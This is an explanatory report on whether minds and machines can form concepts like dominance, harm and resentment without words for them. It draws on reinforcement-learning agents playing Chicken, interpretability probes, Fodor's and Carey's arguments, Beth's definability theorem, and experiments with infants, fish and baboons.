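# Whether learning systems can acquire concepts they have no words for

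## What does it mean to have a concept without a word for it?

People usually learn concepts such as harm, resentment and domination together with the words for them. Philosophers and psychologists have long disputed whether a mind could learn to see what harmful situations have in common without a word for it. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, because their designers choose the training material and can leave a word out of it. This report uses working definitions of the three concepts, all of which philosophers contest: harm is leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, resentment is lasting anger at someone for a wrong one believes they did, and domination is having power over someone that one can use as one pleases.

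*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) shows how a dominance hierarchy can form among learning programs that have no word for it. The experiment uses groups of six simple learning programs, or agents, that play a version of Chicken. In each episode the game pairs the agents at random, and each one plays either *hawk* (press the claim) or *dove* (give way). A hawk that meets a dove gains 5 points and the dove loses 2. Two doves get nothing, and two hawks lose 10 each. An agent observes only its opponent's index number. Its input contains no label for rank or dominance, and its only reward is the points.

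After training, each agent played hawk against some opponents and dove against others. Borrowing from the study of animals, the researchers counted one agent as dominant over another if its rate of playing hawk in their meetings was more than 55 percentage points higher than the other's. By that measure, the groups settled into stable but arbitrary rankings, with 300 groups producing 248 different rankings out of 32,768 possible. The relationships weakened when the researchers added random noise to the index numbers. When they put two experienced agents with four untrained ones, the untrained agents reproduced most of the old ranking among themselves, with a median match of 80 per cent.

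Each agent behaves as though it could predict who will give way to it. It is much less clear that any of them has a concept of dominance. The researchers supplied that word, and they may be the only ones who have the concept. A table with five entries, one for each opponent, would produce the same behaviour, and no agent ever observes how the other five treat one another.

### Concepts, words and representations

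A concept, in the sense used here, is a capacity to sort cases, draw inferences and handle new situations by treating some things as alike in a particular respect. A word is a public sign, and a schoolchild can recite "photosynthesis" without knowing what it means. The dispute is about whether the reverse is possible, with a learner grasping a likeness it has no sign for.

A representation lies between the two. It is an internal state that varies with some feature of the world and that the system uses in its processing. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature. First, the state must carry information about the feature, so that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This means that the mutual information between them, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), must be above zero, where H(X)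 measures how unpredictable X is and H(X|Y) how unpredictable it remains once Y is known. Second, the system must be able to use that information. Third, using it must enable behaviour that still works when circumstances change slightly. Fourth, the state must help cause that behaviour.

Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. A walker uses the information about the streets to get around and does nothing that depends on the ink, so for that walker the map represents only the streets.

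Yetman leaves open whether the representations in a language model amount to concepts, and there is good reason to distinguish the two. Something can carry information without having a concept. A thermometer carries information about temperature, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, but nobody credits it with a concept of heat. Even a full representation might be useful for only one narrow task, as the Chicken agents' records of their opponents seem to be.

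### How a network learns, and how researchers look inside

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The weights start random. A training procedure feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the target, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a huge number of times. The Chicken agents learned by a variant called reinforcement learning, which strengthens the choices that earned more points instead of comparing outputs with targets. In both methods, nobody specifies what the middle layers should compute. The numbers these layers produce from an input are the network's internal activity, and any representations it has must lie in that activity.

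A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, from a list its designers fix in advance. At every position in the training text, the model gives each token on the list a probability, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. No one tells the model what a passage is about during this stage. Companies then train most language models further, on sample conversations and people's ratings of answers, to turn them into assistants.

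Researchers can use a probe to find out whether a model nonetheless tracks, say, which of two characters in a story dominates the other. They mark the dominant character in each of a set of stories, run the stories through the model and record its internal activity. They then train a simple classifier to predict the marks from the recordings, and test it on stories it wasn't trained on. Probes can be very accurate. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes some that read the state of a game board from a network's activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

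A probe's success shows that the information is present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore the information. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies dominance, such as which character speaks more. A flexible enough probe can even learn the classification itself, so careful researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned marks and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. Failure proves little either, since the information may be present in a form too complex for a simple classifier to detect. Probes are further limited in the study of wordless concepts because the marks come from the researchers, so a probe can only test for groupings that somebody already has in mind.

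Steering tests whether a model uses a pattern in its internal activity. Researchers average the activity over stories in which a character dominates and subtract the average over stories in which the character submits. The difference is a pattern v. While the model reads a new story, they change its activity from h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the model then continues the story with that character giving the orders, the pattern influences what it writes. Barez and colleagues count a consistent change like this as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism. The added pattern may disturb several features at once, and a pattern that works on one body of text may fail on another. Researchers can also remove a pattern and check whether the model does worse, but if nothing changes, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

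Probes and interventions sometimes give different results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models trained on both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Probes found spatial information in both. In Chameleon-7B, an intervention along a single direction in the internal activity produced a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points. In BAGEL, the same kind of intervention produced an effect of −7.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a broader intervention on sixteen directions was no more selective. The proposed explanation is that BAGEL's spatial information is entangled with its general abilities. In Yetman's terms, a probe provides evidence for the first condition, carrying information, but an experimenter needs interventions to establish the others.

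### Three senses of "no word for it"

A system's explicit vocabulary can mean the symbols its designers built in, the words in its training text, or the words it can produce to describe its own states. A concept can have a word in one of these vocabularies but not in another.

The Chicken agents' built-in symbols are six index numbers and two moves, and none of them stands for dominance. A language model's built-in symbols are its tokens, and many ordinary words have no token of their own. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism" (the response of living things to the length of the day), which a model may read as several fragments. The training text may still contain the word hundreds of times. Most token lists also include single letters or something close to them, so a model has the symbols to spell "resentment" even if the word never appears in its training text.

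Training text can lack a word and still contain many examples of what the word describes. If someone deleted "resentment" and related words from a library but left the rest of its novels intact, a model trained on the library would still be trained on many stories about brothers who were passed over and families who sat through dinner in silence for twenty years.

A system may have a word for a concept but be unable to apply it to its own internal states. A language model might write a faultless encyclopedia entry on domination yet be unable to report that an internal pattern tracking domination is active. Researchers have trained separate models to translate internal activity into sentences. According to Barez and colleagues, these translators often reconstruct the original input and guess from that, so a fluent description may not be a reading of the state at all.

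These differences determine what an experiment can show. Ordinary web text uses the word "harm" often, so if a probe finds a representation of harm in a model trained on that text, the result doesn't show whether the representation could have formed without the word.

### From sorting to naming

People who disagree about whether an animal or a program has a concept often apply different tests. The least demanding test is sorting, which a system passes if it treats familiar cases alike when they are alike in the relevant respect. The Chicken agents pass it for their own opponents. So did a network from the company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games and, in 2015, matched or beat human players on 29 of 49 of them. In *Space Invaders*, screens that looked quite different produced similar activity inside the network when their expected future scores were similar. Kaj Sotala, writing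 on the forum LessWrong, called this a primitive concept space, with groupings that exist because they help to earn reward. A commenter was unconvinced and asked whether the network had anything like the concept of a ship or a bullet. The commenter noted that human players would adapt quickly if the ship had to fire downwards from the top of the screen.

That objection relies on a harder test, whether a system can generalise to new cases. A system that grasps dominance should be able to watch a few encounters in a group of strangers and anticipate later ones. The Chicken agents cannot do this, because an index number learned in one group gives no information about a new individual.

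Supporting inferences is harder still. If A dominates B and B dominates C, a system with the concept should expect C to yield to A even if the two have never met. That guess would usually have been right in the Chicken groups, where only 17 of the 248 rankings contained a cycle, but nothing in the set-up required any agent to make it. The system might also make inferences that go beyond the ranking, such as expecting C to keep away from food that A is guarding, or to behave differently once A has left.

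The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a stricter requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), which he called the generality constraint. He held that thoughts have parts that can be recombined, so someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G of which they have a conception. Anyone who can think that John is happy and can think about Harry must also be able to think that Harry is happy. By this standard, a system that can represent A as dominating B, and has some conception of pretending and of companies, should be able to represent B as dominating A, A as pretending to dominate B, and a company as dominating a town. An internal alarm that goes off only when one particular rival approaches doesn't meet the requirement, however reliable it is, because it has no parts to recombine.

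*The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for the strong version of Evans's constraint and defends a weaker version. The difference matters when deciding whether animals and machines have concepts. A monkey that could combine "dominates" with any member of its troop and with nothing else would fail Evans's test, but it might satisfy a requirement for only a reasonable range of combinations.

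Naming comes last, when the system produces a word for what it groups together. A person who can define a concept well usually understands it, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, patterned ways, so a handful of well-chosen questions can rule out all of those misunderstandings. A language model's errors need not follow the same patterns. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were right. Yet when models that had defined a concept correctly were asked whether something was an example of it, they were wrong roughly 27 per cent of the time, where guessing would have been wrong half the time. They failed about 40 per cent of the time when they had to produce or edit an example.

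Newer models have since replaced all seven, but the gap remains on some tests. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines reasoning about what other people think and want. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised mental states 99.4 per cent of the time but applied that knowledge correctly only 27.5 per cent of the time. On a second, the gaps ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at applying than at recognising. The order from sorting to naming therefore fits creatures that act before they talk, but a language model starts from text and can do well at naming while doing badly at sorting.

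Whether a system can acquire a concept it has no word for depends on what counts as having a concept. If sorting is enough, six programs playing the game Chicken have already done it. If naming is required, a system by definition can't have the concept until it coins a word. The serious disagreement, which no definition can settle in advance, is over whether a system could generalise and infer from a concept, and combine it with others, without a word for it.

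## Is there a logical argument that no new concept can be learned?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that nobody learns concepts, with or without words for them. He thought the idea of learning a concept was circular, so no experiment could support it.

He first made the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975). His summary at a later symposium, which appears in Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, runs roughly as follows:

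1. Learning a concept, if it happens at all, means forming a hypothesis about what the concept applies to and confirming it from experience.
2. A learner needs concepts to form a hypothesis. A primitive concept, one with no simpler concepts as parts, would have to appear in the hypothesis itself, so the learner would need it in advance.
3. Most concepts are primitive.
4. So nobody learns most concepts.

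Suppose a child is working out what "bully" means. She guesses that bullies are people who hurt weaker people on purpose, and the next few cases fit her guess. But to make that guess, she had to be able to think about people who hurt weaker people on purpose. On Fodor's account, she has learned which word goes with a thought she could already have.

Fodor said that empiricist philosophers since Locke had assumed that nobody learns primitive concepts. But his claim that most concepts are primitive shocked people, because it meant that the concepts behind "dog" and "cancer" were innate too. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), the Harvard psychologist Susan Carey puts the number of innate concepts this implies for English at over 500,000.

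Fodor used similar reasoning against the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children pass through stages of thought, each with a more powerful logic than the last. Fodor thought children could not move from one stage to the next by learning. A child who can think "and", "or" and "not" but has nothing like "every" can't frame the hypothesis that some word means "every". Confirming hypotheses only helps her choose among those she can frame. Fodor said in the debate that the inductive theory of learning presupposes a learner's conceptual resources and so can't explain them (quoted in *Fodor on concepts*, 2013). *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) quotes Fodor's description of Piaget's view before testing whether a language model can discover zero.

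In *LOT 2* (2008) he still held that most everyday concepts are primitive, but he decided that his argument didn't need that claim. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, sets out the later argument, which in outline is:

1. To learn a concept C by testing hypotheses, a learner must consider a hypothesis about things that are C.
2. Anyone who considers such a hypothesis is able to think of things as C.
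3. Anyone able to think of things as C has the concept C.
4. So the learner has C before the test can confirm anything.
5. Learning C requires not having had it beforehand.
6. So nobody can learn C by testing hypotheses.

If all learning is hypothesis testing, then nobody learns any concept, even one clearly made of other concepts, such as GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. Fodor concluded that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused".

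Fodor allowed that people might acquire concepts that are not innate through a process like imprinting, though he would not call it learning. A duckling that sees a moving object soon after hatching comes to follow it, but the sight isn't evidence for any hypothesis the duckling holds. Fodor's later argument therefore leaves room for a system to acquire a concept of resentment it did not start with.

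Fodor also rejected the idea that having a concept is being able to sort things. He held that people sort things by thinking about which ones fall under the concept, so nobody can sort what they can't think about. The Chicken-playing agents are awkward for this view, since a five-entry table could do their sorting and it is hard to believe that such a table thinks about yielding. Fodor could reply that the table doesn't sort its opponents *as* yielding. But then his argument applies only to systems that already think of things as falling under concepts, and it doesn't explain how a system comes to think that way.

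### Does all learning test hypotheses?

In *Learning Matters* (2011), the philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence dispute the charge of circularity even where learners do test hypotheses. They imagine a dancer who has missed a class and watches the others perform a Scottish country dance with eight moves. She forms a picture of the sequence, watches again and corrects it. Eventually she realises that she has left out one move, just before the final turn. She now has all the evidence she needs, and only then puts the whole sequence together in her mind, so she has the confirming evidence before she has the concept.

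Margolis and Laurence reply that learning takes time and can include both acquiring a concept and confirming it. For example, a dancer who lacks confidence might put together the full sequence first and then watch once more to check it. Similarly, a murder includes an intention and a death, which need not happen at the same moment.

Deigan attacks a different assumption, that anyone who does something must have been able to do it. Someone who draws a ball at random from a bag of 10,000 may draw number 58, but she had no ability to draw that ball. Many cognitive scientists think that people search for hypotheses in a partly random way. They start from Bayes' rule, which makes the probability of a hypothesis *h* given data *d*, P(h|d), proportional to P(d|h)P(h), its fit with the data times its prior probability. Nobody could apply the rule to every possible hypothesis, so a learner might instead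 change her current hypothesis at random and tend to keep changes that raise this product. She could then arrive by luck at a hypothesis involving C that she could not have produced at will. If she keeps it, she gains a lasting ability to think about C.

This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't obviously answer Fodor's objection to Piaget, because a random process that rearranges existing parts can only produce concepts that those parts can already express.

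Margolis and Laurence also deny that all learning involves hypotheses. Someone who has the concepts BLACK and SWAN and sees a black swan for the first time immediately forms the concept BLACK SWAN. A simple mechanism might monitor two properties, F and G, and create a concept for their combination whenever it finds many things with both and few with only one. In their view, such a process counts as learning if it reliably produces concepts that match the environment, even if the learner weighs no evidence.

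These examples again combine existing concepts, whereas Carey looks for primitives that a learner could not have put together from what it had before. Her clearest case is the indigo bunting, which migrates more than 3,500 miles by the stars. The part of the sky that marks north shifts over thousands of years, so evolution is unlikely to have built in a picture of the North Star. Instead, a nestling registers the point around which the sky turns and stores the pattern of stars there, without comparing one candidate for north with another. When experimenters raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point, the birds later used that point to set their course.

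Carey grants that the bird's representation is closer to perception than to thought. Her conceptual example is a person who sees a kangaroo for the first time and forms the concept of *animals of the same kind as that one*. The person assumes that some hidden cause gives kangaroos their shape and that later discoveries may overturn first impressions. According to Carey, no definition in terms of earlier concepts could replace the new one, so the person can now think thoughts that were unavailable before. But both learners were already equipped for the new representation. The bunting has a navigation system that depends on locating north, and the person already thinks in terms of kinds of animal. Carey calls this the relatively easy route, and it is less obvious that any learner is equipped in this way for the concept of resentment.

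Neural networks don't fit Fodor's picture of learning well either. Carey takes hypothesis testing to mean entertaining alternatives and choosing among them on the evidence. Ordinary training makes small adjustments to a network's weights, which doesn't require the network to represent a hypothesis about dominance first. Fodor could say that the network acquires its representations without learning them, but that would be a dispute about the word "learning".

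### How a child learns to count

Carey's harder route is bootstrapping, which she also calls Quinian bootstrapping after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Her main example is how children come to understand number words. Before they can count, children have an approximate sense of quantity that can't distinguish ten objects from eleven. They can also track up to three objects individually, without any symbol for how many there are. The grammar of their language gives them words such as "a" and "some", but none of these three resources can represent exactly seven.

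Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" while pointing at objects. At first the list means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". Over the following months a child learns what "one" means and takes every other number word to mean roughly "some". Seven to nine months later she learns "two", then "three" and "four". Carey suggests that for each of these words the child stores a small mental model, such as {j, k} for "two", and applies the word to any set whose members she can pair off with those in the model.

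The child now has two separate skills, reciting the list and recognising small sets. At some point she notices that when she counts three objects, the last word she says is the word she already uses for sets of three. This prompts her to match the order of the words to the order of the sets, each of which has one more member than the one before. She concludes that if one word stands for *n* objects, the next word stands for *n* + 1. Applying this rule beyond "four" gives "seven" an exact meaning for the first time. She reaches this point a year and a half to two years after she first recites the list.

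In this account, the child first learns the words as placeholders with almost no meaning, so learning "seven" doesn't require the concept SEVEN. Shea's *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content* (2011) analyzes how Carey avoids Fodor's paradox. Its central idea, as the title states, is that the content of earlier representations doesn't explain how the new one is acquired.

Bootstrapping offers a way to learn new concepts, but Carey (2011) writes in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* that it requires explicit external symbols, such as words or mathematical signs. She also knows of no proposal for how a creature without language could build concepts of objects, number, agency or causes from purely perceptual ones, and she takes this as one reason to think such concepts are innate. In a commentary on her book, *Beyond the building blocks model*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) agree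 that people learn new primitives but think other processes can produce them too. If Carey is right about the hard cases, a learner may need some sign, though not necessarily the usual word, as a placeholder for a concept until the sign acquires a meaning.

### Does bootstrapping presuppose what it explains?

Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap* (2006) that the child's evidence doesn't single out the natural numbers. If number words worked like the hours on a clock, with "one" following "twelve", a child would make the same observations about sets of one, two and three, and could draw the same conclusion that the next word means one more. To rule out the clock system, it seems the child must already assume that numbers never loop back, which is part of what bootstrapping was supposed to explain.

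Carey accepts that a child who has worked out the first ten or so number words doesn't yet have a general concept of the integers. Children realise later that there is no highest number, and she attributes this to further learning. Her reply narrows the claim about what the child learns at this stage, but even an exact grasp of seven is more than any of the child's earlier systems could supply.

The philosopher Georges Rey makes a related point using Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction. Any set of evidence fits endlessly many rules that agree on the cases seen so far but differ on later ones, so something must make the learner favour one rule. Carey replies that every learning mechanism has built-in constraints, which psychologists can discover by experiment. She is trying to explain how children generalise, and she doesn't think she also has to justify it.

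Rey's main objection is that Carey confuses possessing a concept with manifesting it. A concept is manifest when someone can use it in thought now, and possessed when it could become manifest. Rey argues that bootstrapping might make the concept SEVEN manifest without adding to what the child's mind could express. Carey answers that, in this sense of "possess", everyone is born possessing every concept they will ever use, which nobody disputes. But she concedes that if infants had enough logic to define the integers, as mathematicians can from the number one and the operation of adding one, she would withdraw her claim that learning the integers increases expressive power. Nobody yet knows how much logic infants start with.

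Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman built a computer model in 2012 that starts with such resources. Carey describes it in her reply to Rey. The model receives sets of one to ten objects paired with number words, in roughly the proportions in which parents use them. It begins with concepts for sets of one, two, three and four things, the order of the counting words, an if-then operation, an operation that removes members from a set, and recursion, which lets a rule call on itself. It prefers short rules to long ones. After considering more than 11,000 candidates, it settles on a rule that amounts to this:

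count(S) = "one" if S has one member; otherwise, the word after count(S with one member removed).

For three apples, the rule takes one away, then another, and arrives at "one". It then moves forward two words to "three". Much as children do, the model learns "one", then "two", then "three" before it finds the general rule.

Carey objects that nobody has shown that toddlers have this much logic. She also points out that the model never gains expressive power, since its starting operations could already express the counting rule. Piantadosi and his colleagues think novelty comes from combining existing parts. Their model builds hypotheses from those parts and tests them, as Fodor said a learner must, yet it acquires a counting rule it didn't start with.

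The starting operations can be far more general than these. In *The Computational Origin of Representation* (2021), Piantadosi builds structures from combinators, which are bare rules for rearranging symbols. Two are enough to construct any computable function:

K x y = x

S x y z = x z (y z)

K keeps the first of two things and discards the second. The combination S K K returns whatever it receives, because S K K x = K x (K x) = x. K (S K K) therefore keeps the second thing and discards the first. This lets K and K (S K K) serve as "true" and "false" in a system that had no operation for truth. Their meanings come from how they behave in the larger structure. A follower of Fodor can still argue that the structures were expressible all along. But if two rules this simple can express every computable function, a limit on expressive power rules out very little that a learner might need.

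### When an old vocabulary already contains a new concept

In 1953, Evert Willem Beth proved a theorem about exactly when a new term adds nothing to an old vocabulary. It applies to first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some" as applied to individuals. nLab's *Beth definability theorem* traces the idea to Alessandro Padoa in 1900.

Let L be the old vocabulary, P a new predicate, and T a theory that uses both. T fixes P if any two structures that have the same individuals, satisfy T and agree on everything in L must also agree on which individuals are P. To put this in symbols, write the theory a second time with P′ in place of P. T fixes P when

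T(P) ∪ T(P′) ⊢ ∀x (P(x) ↔ P′(x)).

Beth's theorem states that in that case there is a formula φ(x), written in L alone, such that

T ⊢ ∀x (P(x) ↔ φ(x)).

In other words, if the theory and the old facts settle what is P, the old vocabulary already contains a definition of P.

Suppose the old vocabulary has only the relation "outranks", and no two animals outrank each other. A theory introduces the word "boss" with two rules: there is a boss, and a boss outranks everyone else. There can't be two bosses, because each would outrank the other, so the ranking determines who the boss is. "Boss" can therefore be defined in the old vocabulary as an animal that outranks all the others. Without the first rule, the ranking no longer determines who the boss is, because there might be no boss even if one animal outranks all the others.

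One standard proof uses William Craig's theorem that if one statement implies another, the first implies some statement in their shared vocabulary that in turn implies the second. When T fixes P, the theory about P together with "*c* is P" implies that if the theory about P′ holds, then *c* is P′. These two statements share only the old vocabulary and the name *c*, so the intermediate statement provides the definition of P.

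The theorem creates a dilemma for any claim that a system has formed a new concept. Suppose a system with no word for domination develops a theory containing a new symbol for it. If the theory, together with the facts the system could already state, determines who dominates whom, then the old vocabulary could already express domination. If it doesn't, two situations could match in every fact the system could previously state and still differ in who dominates whom. For example, people in two households might give and obey the same orders, but the person in charge could punish a refusal in only one of them. A system that could not represent threats could not tell the households apart.

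Neither possibility rules out acquiring the concept. In the first case, the system might still have to find the definition. In the second, it needs something besides its old facts, such as a new kind of observation or a new assumption. Carey's kangaroo example seems to fit the second case, because contact with the animal helps determine what the new concept refers to.

Another limit of Beth's theorem, which matters for real learners, is that it fails if we consider only finite structures. Suppose we strictly rank a finite group of animals and mark every second one, starting with the second from the top. In a finite group, two rules settle which animals have marks: the top animal has none, and of any two neighbours in the ranking exactly one has a mark. Yet no first-order formula using only "outranks" picks out the marked animals in finite groups of every size. A child could do it by walking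 down the line saying "no, yes, no, yes". She is repeating an operation. First-order formulas can't express such repetition in general, but the recursion in Piantadosi's model can. So whether a system can express a concept depends on which operations we assume it has.

The theorem also fails if formulas may use only a fixed number of variables. *Epimorphisms in Cylindric Algebras and Definability in Finite Variable Logic* (Andréka, Comer and colleagues, 2008) shows this for every finite limit *n* above one, as long as structures may have at least *n* + 2 members. A limit on variables is loosely like a limit on how many individuals someone can keep in mind at once.

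Even where a definition exists, it may be far too long to use. Harvey Friedman proved in 1976 that no computable function of a theory's length limits the length of the definitions the theory guarantees. For any computable limit, such as the square of the theory's length or two to the power of that length, some theory fixes a predicate whose shortest definition is longer. Grünstäudl (2024) devotes a chapter to this problem in *The Beth-Definability Theorem and the Complexity of Explicit Definitions*.

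### What a system could express and what it can use

The strongest conclusion that survives these replies is that a learner can't test a hypothesis it can't represent, and that if it only ever combines what it already has, it can't get beyond what those combinations express. It doesn't follow that the learner had formed each combination before it learned anything.

The difference is partly a matter of search. Suppose a learner has ten basic symbols and the concept it needs is a particular string of twenty. There are 10²⁰ strings of that length, too many to try. But suppose the string consists of four pieces of five symbols, and each piece is useful enough on its own for the learner to notice and keep. There are only 100,000 strings of five. Once the learner treats the four pieces as new symbols, it has fourteen symbols, and there are 38,416 ways to string four of them together. The whole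 search takes fewer than 140,000 attempts. The learner can express exactly the same concepts as before, but it can now find one that it couldn't have found by searching through strings of the original symbols.

*A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* relies on this kind of reuse to explain how people develop complex ideas even though they can consider only a few ideas at a time. A program that invents a predicate to shorten its own rules benefits similarly. The benefit depends on the parts of a concept being useful before the whole concept is complete, which is not guaranteed for any particular concept.

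The same distinction applies to neural networks. A network of a given size can compute only the functions that some setting of its weights produces, and training can't extend that range. The range may include a function that tracks domination across strangers, companies and towns, but an untrained network with random weights still lacks the concept because it can't yet sort cases by it. Carey's number words are placeholders that a child can keep while she works out what they mean. Neither Fodor's argument nor Beth's theorem requires the placeholder to be a word, and a stable pattern of activity in a brain or a network might serve instead.

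## Do people and animals have such concepts without the words?

Studies of infants and animals show how much a mind can do without the kind of sign that, in Carey's account of counting, helps a child build a concept. A ten-month-old understands at most a few common words, and nobody supposes that "dominate" or "harm" is among them. Fish and baboons have no words. Adults also provide evidence, because languages differ in what they have words for, and some brain diseases destroy people's knowledge of what words mean.

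### Who gives way to whom

Infants can't answer questions, but they tend to look longer at events they didn't expect, so psychologists time how long they look. *Big and Mighty* (Thomsen, 2011), which Carey co-wrote, used this method with 144 infants. The infants watched a cartoon of two blocks, one large and one small, each with an eye and a mouth. At first the blocks crossed the stage one at a time, in opposite directions. Then both set out at once, bumped into each other in the middle and backed off. In one ending, the small block bowed down and shuffled aside to let the large one pass. In the other, the large block gave way.

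Sixteen infants aged 11 to 16 months looked at the final frame for an average of 20 seconds when the large block had yielded and 12 seconds when the small one had. A second experiment, with 64 infants, tested when this difference appears. Eight-month-olds showed no reliable difference. Ten-month-olds looked for 21.7 seconds when the large block yielded and 14.4 when the small one did, and infants aged 12 to 13 months looked for 29 and 18 seconds. Each age group had only 16 infants, and the result for ten-month-olds barely reached statistical significance, so there is stronger evidence for the effect than for when it begins.

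The blocks' size affected how long infants looked only when the blocks were in each other's way. To check whether a large block falling forward is more eye-catching than a small one, Thomsen showed other infants the same bow from a block alone on the stage, and from a block standing behind the other one. In both cases the infants looked about equally long whichever block bowed. Infants also showed no preference when faceless blocks glided past each other.

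Thomsen points out that American babies are unlikely to have seen anyone bow down before a larger rival. They may have seen an older child take a toy from a younger one. But a struggle over a toy looks nothing like two blocks meeting on a stage, so an infant who uses the first to predict the second must be responding to something more abstract that the two events share.

Infants who expect the larger of two agents to win could be relying on something as simple as "big things get their way". Mascaro and Csibra (2012), in *Representation of stable social dominance relations by human infants*, found that infants also use past victories: 15-month-olds, and to a lesser extent 12-month-olds, expected an agent who had beaten another in one conflict to win again in a different one. Pun, Birch and Baron (2022), in *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships based on visual access*, found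 that infants of 9 to 12 months expected an agent with more allies to win, but only if the allies could see the conflict. Size, past success and watching allies have little in common visually, yet infants draw the same conclusion from each. That is better evidence for a concept than any one of these results alone, although no experiment has shown the same infant using all three.

It is less clear whether infants can work out a ranking. In a study by Mascaro and Csibra, infants aged 12 and 15 months saw A prevail over B and B over C, but formed no expectation about A and C. The researchers concluded that infants think of dominance as a relationship between two particular agents, not as a trait of one agent. In a later experiment with puppets, however, infants looked longer when an elephant beat a hippo after earlier contests had implied that the hippo ranked higher.

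In all these studies, dominance means winning conflicts. *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance* distinguishes dominance from social status in general, which can rest on anything a group values. A landlord whom no tenant dares to challenge has power without winning any conflicts, and the experiments don't show whether an infant could recognise that kind of power.

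### Rank among fish and baboons

Fish can infer which of two rivals ranks higher without seeing them fight each other, an inference the infants in Mascaro and Csibra's study did not make. In *Fish can infer social rank by observation alone* (2007), Logan Grosenick, Tricia Clement and Russell Fernald let male cichlids watch fights between five rivals in neighbouring compartments. They arranged the fights so that A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E. Each watcher then had a choice between two rivals it had never seen fight each other. Males of this species tend to approach the weaker of two rivals, and the watchers spent more time near E than A, and more near D than B. The choice between B and D is more informative because each had won one fight and lost one, so a watcher could not choose between them by counting victories.

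The cichlids may not need a concept of rank to choose between rivals. Hotta, Ueno and colleagues (2020), in *Transitive inference in cleaner wrasses (Labroides dimidiatus)*, gave four wrasses a similar problem using pictures. The researchers rewarded them for choosing B over A, C over B, D over C and E over D, and the wrasses then tended to choose D over B. The researchers note that some mammals, birds and paper wasps can also pass such tests. Simple learning by reward may be enough. Choosing E always brought a reward, so D might gain some appeal by appearing next to it, while B appeared next to A, which never brought one. A cichlid might likewise give each rival a single score for how dangerous it looks and approach the one with the lower score, without thinking about one rival dominating another.

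Baboons provide stronger evidence because researchers can test what a baboon knows about relationships between other baboons. *Bioacoustic Field Research* describes an experiment in which the primatologist Dorothy Cheney and her colleagues played recorded calls to wild baboons from a hidden loudspeaker. A dominant female often grunts as she approaches a lower-ranking mother, who may answer with a submissive bark. The researchers reversed the roles, so that a low-ranking female seemed to grunt and a high-ranking one to bark in fear. Listeners responded more strongly to this than to a version that also included grunts from a third female, who outranked both and so gave the high-ranking one a reason to be afraid.

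Thore Bergman, Jacinta Beehner, Cheney and Robert Seyfarth extended the method in *Hierarchical classification by rank and kinship in baboons* (2003). Female baboons inherit their rank from their mothers, so whole families rank above or below one another. The researchers played call sequences in which a lower-ranking female seemed to threaten a higher-ranking one, who screamed. Listening baboons reacted more strongly when the two females came from different families than when they were relatives. A reversal between sisters changes little for other baboons, but a reversal between families might upset the hierarchy. *Insights into the evolution of social systems and species from baboon studies* describes this as knowledge of nested ranks. Baboons could not get this knowledge from a single score for each animal, because such scores don't show which animals belong to the same family.

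These experiments are also relevant to Evans's requirement that a thinker be able to recombine the parts of a thought. A listener who has only known A to threaten B must understand B threatening A, and her surprise suggests that she does. As far as anyone has shown, she can do this only with members of her own troop, much like the monkey imagined earlier.

### Helpers and hinderers

The best-known evidence that infants understand harm comes from Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom's *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). The infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it back down. When an experimenter offered the infants both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. In other comparisons, infants preferred a helper to a neutral character and a neutral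 character to a hinderer, so they seemed to like helping and dislike hindering.

A much larger study did not find the effect. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports a repeat of the hill experiment by ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories. Following a common plan, 37 laboratories tested 567 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Some infants watched a character trying to climb, and about 49 per cent of them chose the helper, which is close to chance. The rest watched the same pushes applied to an inanimate object, and about 56 per cent of them chose the character who had pushed it up. The original experiment can no longer support the claim that infants of this age dislike those who do harm.

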